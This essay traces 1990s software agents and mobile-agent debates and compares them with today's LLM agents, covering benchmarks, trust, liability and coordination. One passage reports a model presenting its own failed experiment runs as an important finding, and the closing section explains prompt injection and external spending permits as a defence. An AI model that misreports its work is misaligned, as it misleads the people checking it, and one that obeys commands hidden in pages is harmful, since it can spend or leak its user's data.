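Nwana and Ndumu took part in FIPA's work, but they expected its language to have the same faults as KQML. The message types were vague, and designers did not know when to use many of them. In their own demonstrations, Nwana and Ndumu usually needed only a few. Formal logic could make the definitions precise, but the average designer was not an expert in it. It was also unclear how to test whether an agent conformed to the standard.

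Even with a common message format, agents need a shared ontology, an agreed list of concepts and their meanings, covering things like types of fare and legs of a journey. An agent can interpret "first leg" if it has identified the task as planning a trip, but the words may mean something else in another task. KQML and FIPA ACL relied on designers being able to treat the message format, the task and the subject matter separately, which Nwana and Ndumu thought unrealistic.

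Nwana and Ndumu suspected that the problem of shared ontologies had no short-term solution. A general ontology for every subject would be bloated and still leave out details that specialists needed. Smaller ontologies for particular tasks were more practical, but the two researchers thought that even getting the car industry to agree on one for selling cars would be difficult. Without progress on ontologies, they expected agent communication languages to have limited and short-lived success at best.

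The airline's flight database is another obstacle, because it is probably an old system that wasn't designed to work with agents. Programmers can rewrite it, put a separate translation program in front of it or add code to the database system itself. In each case, someone has to work out how the old system's data correspond to the shared ontology, and few projects were trying to automate that work.

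If all this succeeds, the agent still has to plan the trip and coordinate the suppliers. It should book the flight and hotel before it arranges local transport, and the taxi should be waiting when the train arrives. Nwana and Ndumu thought this was the only one of the six obstacles that researchers were tackling adequately, because researchers could borrow established methods from artificial intelligence. A good planner is of little use if the agent cannot find the airline or understand its timetable, but Nwana and Ndumu complained that too many papers dealt with planning and coordination and neglected the other obstacles.

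Finally, the agent has to monitor the plan. A strike or a storm may disrupt the trip, so the agent must find relevant news, understand reports written for people and decide whether to change the bookings. These tasks raise most of the earlier difficulties again, and each project dealt with them differently.

### Were mobile agents a solution without a problem?

Nwana and Ndumu criticised mobile agents more harshly than any other kind, calling them "still a solution with no clear problem". Programmers had produced hundreds of experimental systems for building mobile agents, but no clear application that required them.

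Danny Lange of General Magic, who had been the chief designer of a mobile agent system called Aglets, had defended the technology at a conference in 1998. As Nwana and Ndumu report, he gave seven reasons for using mobile agents:

- they reduce the load on the network;
- they overcome delays in the network;
- they carry their own communication protocols with them;
- they work independently of the computer that sent them;
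- they adapt to changing conditions;
- they can run on different kinds of computer;
- they are robust when something fails.

Lange argued that these qualities make software that runs across many computers easier to design and maintain. Nwana and Ndumu accepted that a mobile agent might help a user in London deal with a distant server in New York when the network was slow, but they complained that nobody had found a task that required a mobile agent. Lange's reasons don't answer that complaint, because they concern how well a system runs.

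One of White's own examples supports their complaint. He imagined an agent that waits on the airline's computer until the day of a flight, then checks the flight every hour and tells the passenger about any delay. The airline can offer the same service by storing the passenger's address and sending a message. A mobile agent is better only if the passenger wants a check that the airline doesn't provide, and even then the airline must be willing to run a stranger's program.

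Travel also created technical problems. Telescript moved an agent's complete running state, which Nwana and Ndumu said could be slow and resource-intensive for a large agent that was doing several things at once. Moving less of the state made agents more complicated to write. A travelling agent also faced all six obstacles of the transatlantic trip and the security risks of running on other people's machines. Nwana and Ndumu thought useful mobile agents might emerge only after someone had fully developed stationary agents for the same tasks, but they did not advise researchers to abandon the idea.

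## How is the episode used in arguments about today's agents, and do the arguments hold?

Some writers cite the 1990s to warn that agents will disappoint people again. Others complain that today's developers ignore decades of research, and still others look to the old systems for ideas worth copying. The warning is much weaker now where it depends on what programs can understand, but it still applies to trust and to who pays for an agent's mistakes.

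### The warning

Pattie Maes now gives the warning too. In January 2025 she told WIRED that "extremely naive" engineers were spending too little time on how people and computers interact. She thought their recklessness could bring on another AI winter, a period when disappointment drives money and interest out of the field. Rogers reports in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* that she was as optimistic as ever about automation for individuals, but objected that engineers optimised agents for technical performance and neglected their users. Agents were still easy to trick, and users trusted answers from AI tools when they shouldn't.

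Rogers also revisits the magazine's 1995 interview with Maes, who predicted that people would ask who is responsible for an agent's actions, for example when it buys something its owner doesn't want.

Chirag Shah of the University of Washington warned in *Here come agents* (2025) that developers were excited about what generative AI could do and gave too little thought to what it should do. He thought they risked producing "glorified Clippys", after the popular name for Microsoft's paper clip.

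The argument behind such warnings is that the agents of the 1990s failed for reasons that still apply, so today's agents will probably fail too. But different products failed for different reasons. Neglect of users explains a good deal about the failure of the Office Assistant, which kept offering unwanted help. It explains much less about the failure of Telescript, whose agents had almost nowhere to go, or of the trip-planning agents, which could not interpret an airline's data.

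### The six obstacles today

Nwana and Ndumu listed six obstacles to an automated trip in 1999. Most of them are much smaller for an LLM agent such as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026:

- Finding suppliers: An LLM agent can search the web as a person would, so it does not depend on a hand-made directory of agents. In the results table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model scores 82.1% on a search test called WANDR, by a relaxed standard. It is harder to judge which of the suppliers are honest.
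- Exchanging messages: Developers now have common formats. With Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, a program offers its functions to a model along with a description of each in ordinary language. With Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in April 2025, an agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and explains how to contact it.
- Agreeing on meanings: This obstacle has shrunk the most. A language model can usually tell from the context that a "first leg" is part of a journey, or that "War and Peace" is a book, without anyone writing an ontology.
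- Old software: An agent can operate a program through its screen, so nobody has to write a translation program first. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that the new models helped its engineers move software to new systems in cases that were otherwise infeasible.
- Planning: Researchers already had good methods in 1999. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 can now run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of other agents.
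- Monitoring: A model can read a news report about an airport strike, which Nwana and Ndumu thought would require a very rich ontology. Models are less dependable at noticing when their own work has gone wrong.

Nwana and Ndumu also collected requests that a really useful information agent should be able to handle, and said that virtually no system could. One was to summarise the mail from Bob and present the summary when the user has a 15-minute gap, and another was to write a report on the latest financial results of six competitors, spending only £400 on access fees. An LLM agent with access to the user's mail and calendar can now do the first. It can also do most of the second, if someone trusts it to spend the money.

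Telescript agents had few places to visit. That has also changed, because an LLM agent can use an ordinary website without the site's owner installing anything. Large companies may still keep agents apart. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) contrasts an open "web of agents", which any agent could join, with "walled gardens" run by single companies. In March 2025, for example, Meta gave businesses free service agents for their Facebook and Instagram pages, but only people on those platforms can reach them. A walled garden could screen out fraudulent agents and insure customers against mistakes, but it would concentrate power in a few companies. AT&T's PersonaLink was a walled garden that had to build its customer base from scratch. Meta already has customers, so PersonaLink's failure is weak evidence that closed networks will fail this time.

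### Has the missing component arrived?

Optimists answer this warning by arguing that the 1990s agents lacked one essential component, the ability to understand language and the world, and that large language models supply it. Botti (2025) reports in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that Bill Gates argued along these lines in 2023, saying that advances in AI were finally making practical a kind of software he had imagined for decades. The promises of the 1990s have also returned. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI says that the model can take on "many time-consuming life tasks for you", faster than the user could.

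The optimists' best support is the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. In one project, a client wants a 3D model of her engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and in another, a tree-care company needs a one-minute cartoon advertisement. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's version is at least as good.

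When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 41.3%, while the next-best model in Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 21.3%. Some of the rise to 15.8% came from how the testers ran the models. They allowed up to 24 hours for a project and added a second agent to criticise the work, because agents tended to overrate their own results.

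An agent that scores 41.3% still fails more often than it succeeds, but delegating to it may be worthwhile. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, checking the agent's version takes one hour, and a rejected version is worthless. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating saves an average of 10p − 1 hours, not counting the agent's fee. The client therefore loses 45 minutes per project at a 2.5% success rate and saves about three hours at 41.3%.

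This calculation assumes that the client can recognise bad work. The Center for AI Safety describes a project in which GPT‑5.5 had to redesign a bathroom. It delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An automated judge the Center tried accepted 17.9% of GPT‑5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators accepted 6.25%. The Center says this is because a good judge has to open and inspect the files in professional software, which is what today's agents do worst.

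Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, obtained less encouraging results with tasks from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the group's standard for employees on any task. The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

In an earlier round, the leading models' work met on average 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, called such a score "still a failed task", because a person has to find and correct every mistake. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. But Hong and colleagues had also removed one task, making basic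 charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks and the standards differ. A freelance project comes with a written brief and the client's files, while much of Epoch's work requires judging what is worth doing or reporting. An agent can also match a freelancer's work without meeting every item on an employer's list.

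Agents are also unreliable in business systems. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes AutomationBench, a test that gives agents tasks involving sales records, inboxes and calendars, with 47 real tools in all, and checks the final state of the records. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%. In a similar test of agents in company software, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July that the best model completed 51% of tasks. Under the rule Eric Horvitz used for Lookout, an agent that succeeds half the time should act unsupervised only if a failure does less harm than a success does good. Sorting sales leads may meet that condition, but paying staff does not.

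These scores also count against part of a forecast by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry. In *AI agents hype versus reality redux*, published in early 2025, he expected that year's agents to be unreliable demonstrations. He thought agents would eventually do a huge share of knowledge work, but probably not this decade "except in narrow use cases". The Remote Labor Index ranges from jewellery design to audio production, so an agent that succeeds on 41.3% of it has gone beyond narrow use cases. Marcus was more accurate about reliability, as the business tests show.

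### Was capability ever the only obstacle?

Sceptics answer that a more capable agent can still fail to attract users. Shah and White (2024) argue this most fully in *Agents Are Not Enough*. Their history of failed agents goes back to the 1950s and includes expert systems and multi-agent systems, but it leaves out Maes's assistants, General Magic and Clippy. Their case about today's agents therefore rests less on the 1990s products than on their account of what users need.

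Shah and White define an agent's value as its perceived benefit minus its perceived cost, which includes the user's time and privacy. An agent that keeps asking for clarification may take more time than it saves, but it still needs to ask at the right times. If a purchase requires a new password, the agent might reset it or consult the user first, depending on the task and the person. Shah and White also expect people to take time to accept agents, even where the benefits are clear. They point out that paying bills online has many advantages but is still uncommon in much of the world.

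They propose dividing the work among three kinds of program. An "Assistant" knows the user well and manages several "Sims", which each represent one side of the user's preferences and behaviour and deal with specialised agents on the user's behalf. A Sim is close to the "alter ego" that Maes promised in 1995. Jaron Lanier asked whether such a program's simplified picture of a person is good enough to act on, and the same question applies to Sims.

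Some of these difficulties shrink as models improve, since a better model should be better at deciding when to ask. Others depend on the user's understanding. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), researchers gave typical tasks to 31 people using two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities often did not match their expectations. The agents were also poor at judging their own knowledge and limits, which made them hard to work with. Ben Shneiderman had made a similar point about predictability in 1997. Both agents are now old, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of problems users meet than of how common those problems are today.

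Companies also have trouble trusting agents. According to O'Reilly's *Posthuman: We All Built Agents. Nobody Built HR*, technology executives say they cannot trust agents with their data because the systems that would make trust possible do not exist yet. They rarely complain that agents are not smart enough to work with it. Some companies are adapting login and access controls that they set up for human employees.

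Maes's question about the unwanted purchase has only a partial answer. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that almost every state has adopted, provides that two "electronic agents" can make a contract even if no person reviewed it. The shop can therefore usually hold the agent's owner to the sale. The Act does not settle whether the developer must compensate the owner. A better model would make fewer unwanted purchases, but someone would still have to pay for those it made. Insurance of the kind *The Agentic Economy* mentions would be one solution.

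The sceptics are right that capability is not enough, but it doesn't follow that today's agents will fail as the earlier ones did. Customers can adapt to a product that is useful enough, though few companies would have reorganised themselves around Microsoft Bob. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude and heard that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around it. These companies were already customers, so the interviews don't show how many others tried agents and gave up.

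The AI winter has not arrived either, nearly two years after Maes raised the possibility. The earlier boom collapsed faster. Both Bob and PersonaLink had closed by the end of 1996, two years after the boom began. Maes has meanwhile turned to a different concern, asking in MIT's *Rather than simply making machines smarter* what will happen when people rely on "super-smart systems" every day for their whole work and life. This worry resembles Lanier's and grows more serious the better the agents work.

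### Have developers forgotten what researchers knew?

Vicent Botti, a professor in Valencia who has long worked on multi-agent systems, thinks today's developers are reinventing the wheel. He argues that "agentic AI" is a new name for intelligent agents and "multiagentic" a new name for multi-agent systems. One of his examples is IBM's description of a home where a central system coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances to save energy. He points out that researchers have studied such systems for decades. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues also note at the start of *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (2024) that the idea of AI agents "is not new".

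Botti does not claim that the old agents were as good. Many of them used an architecture called belief–desire–intention, in which a program records its goals and what it takes to be true, and commits to some of those goals. These agents typically chose from a fixed library of plans. Botti grants that a language model can take an arbitrary instruction, break it into steps and write the code to carry them out, and he considers the excitement justified.

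He mainly wants developers to reuse the research on how agents coordinate. He imagines a sales team of AI agents, in which one finds potential customers, another writes emails and a third schedules calls. There are well-known methods for dividing up such work. Suppose agent A needs 2 minutes to write a batch of emails and 3 to schedule the calls, while agent B needs 3 and 8. If A writes the emails because it is faster at them, B has to schedule the calls, and the total is 10 minutes. Swapping the tasks reduces the total to 6. A language model could work this out for two agents, but a standard assignment algorithm guarantees the best division for hundreds.

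The case for reviving agent communication languages is weaker. Botti expects developers to rediscover the need for structured messages, because agents that write to each other in ordinary language can be wordy and misunderstand each other. He sees MCP as a step in the right direction. But KQML and FIPA ACL had problems too, and a language model can often work out what a loosely written message means.

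Nwana and Ndumu made the same complaint about the researchers of the 1990s, accusing them of reinventing wheels and "re-labelling" old concepts when they could have drawn on first-class work from the late 1970s and 1980s. They also thought that too many academics were "solution merchants looking for problems", who produced elaborate theories of rational agents without a real task in mind. If they were right, some of the literature that Botti wants developers to read was of little practical use even when it was new. Nwana and Ndumu held that problems, rather than methods, define a field, and their own ZEUS toolkit freely combined existing techniques. By that standard, auctions and assignment algorithms are worth recovering because today's agents also have to divide up work.

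Botti's complaint also gives little support to the warning about another collapse. Neither General Magic nor Microsoft failed because its engineers didn't know enough of the research on multi-agent systems. Developers who ignore earlier research may still waste time and repeat mistakes. Botti mentions early experiments in which language models got stuck asking each other questions in a loop.

### Permits for today's agents

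Botti also recommends earlier work on limiting an agent's autonomy. Telescript's permits are one example, and they suit the trust problem well because the system enforced their caps on an agent's resources from outside the agent. For the report on six competitors, the user could write "spend no more than £400" in the instructions, but the model might add up the fees wrongly or follow a website's instructions to spend more. If the payment service refuses any payment that would take the total over £400, the limit holds even when the agent makes these mistakes.

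The user's employer or a publisher could add a lower limit of its own, as in Telescript. Telescript also required agents to identify whom they represented. The same rule would answer part of Maes's question about responsibility, but not the part about a purchase the owner never wanted.

Permits are less effective against prompt injection, in which attackers hide commands in web pages and emails. Telescript's agents hardly faced this danger. White's shopping agent compared a price with a number its owner had chosen, and nothing in the warehouse's catalogue could give it a new goal. An LLM agent can manage without an ontology because it reads a web page as language, but for the same reason it may mistake a sentence on the page for an instruction from its owner.

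A spending cap limits how much of the user's money a successful attack can take, but there is no equivalent cap for information. An agent with permission to read customer records and send email can leak the whole list in one message. A permit for such an agent would have to restrict combinations of actions, for example by blocking messages to outsiders once the agent has opened private records.
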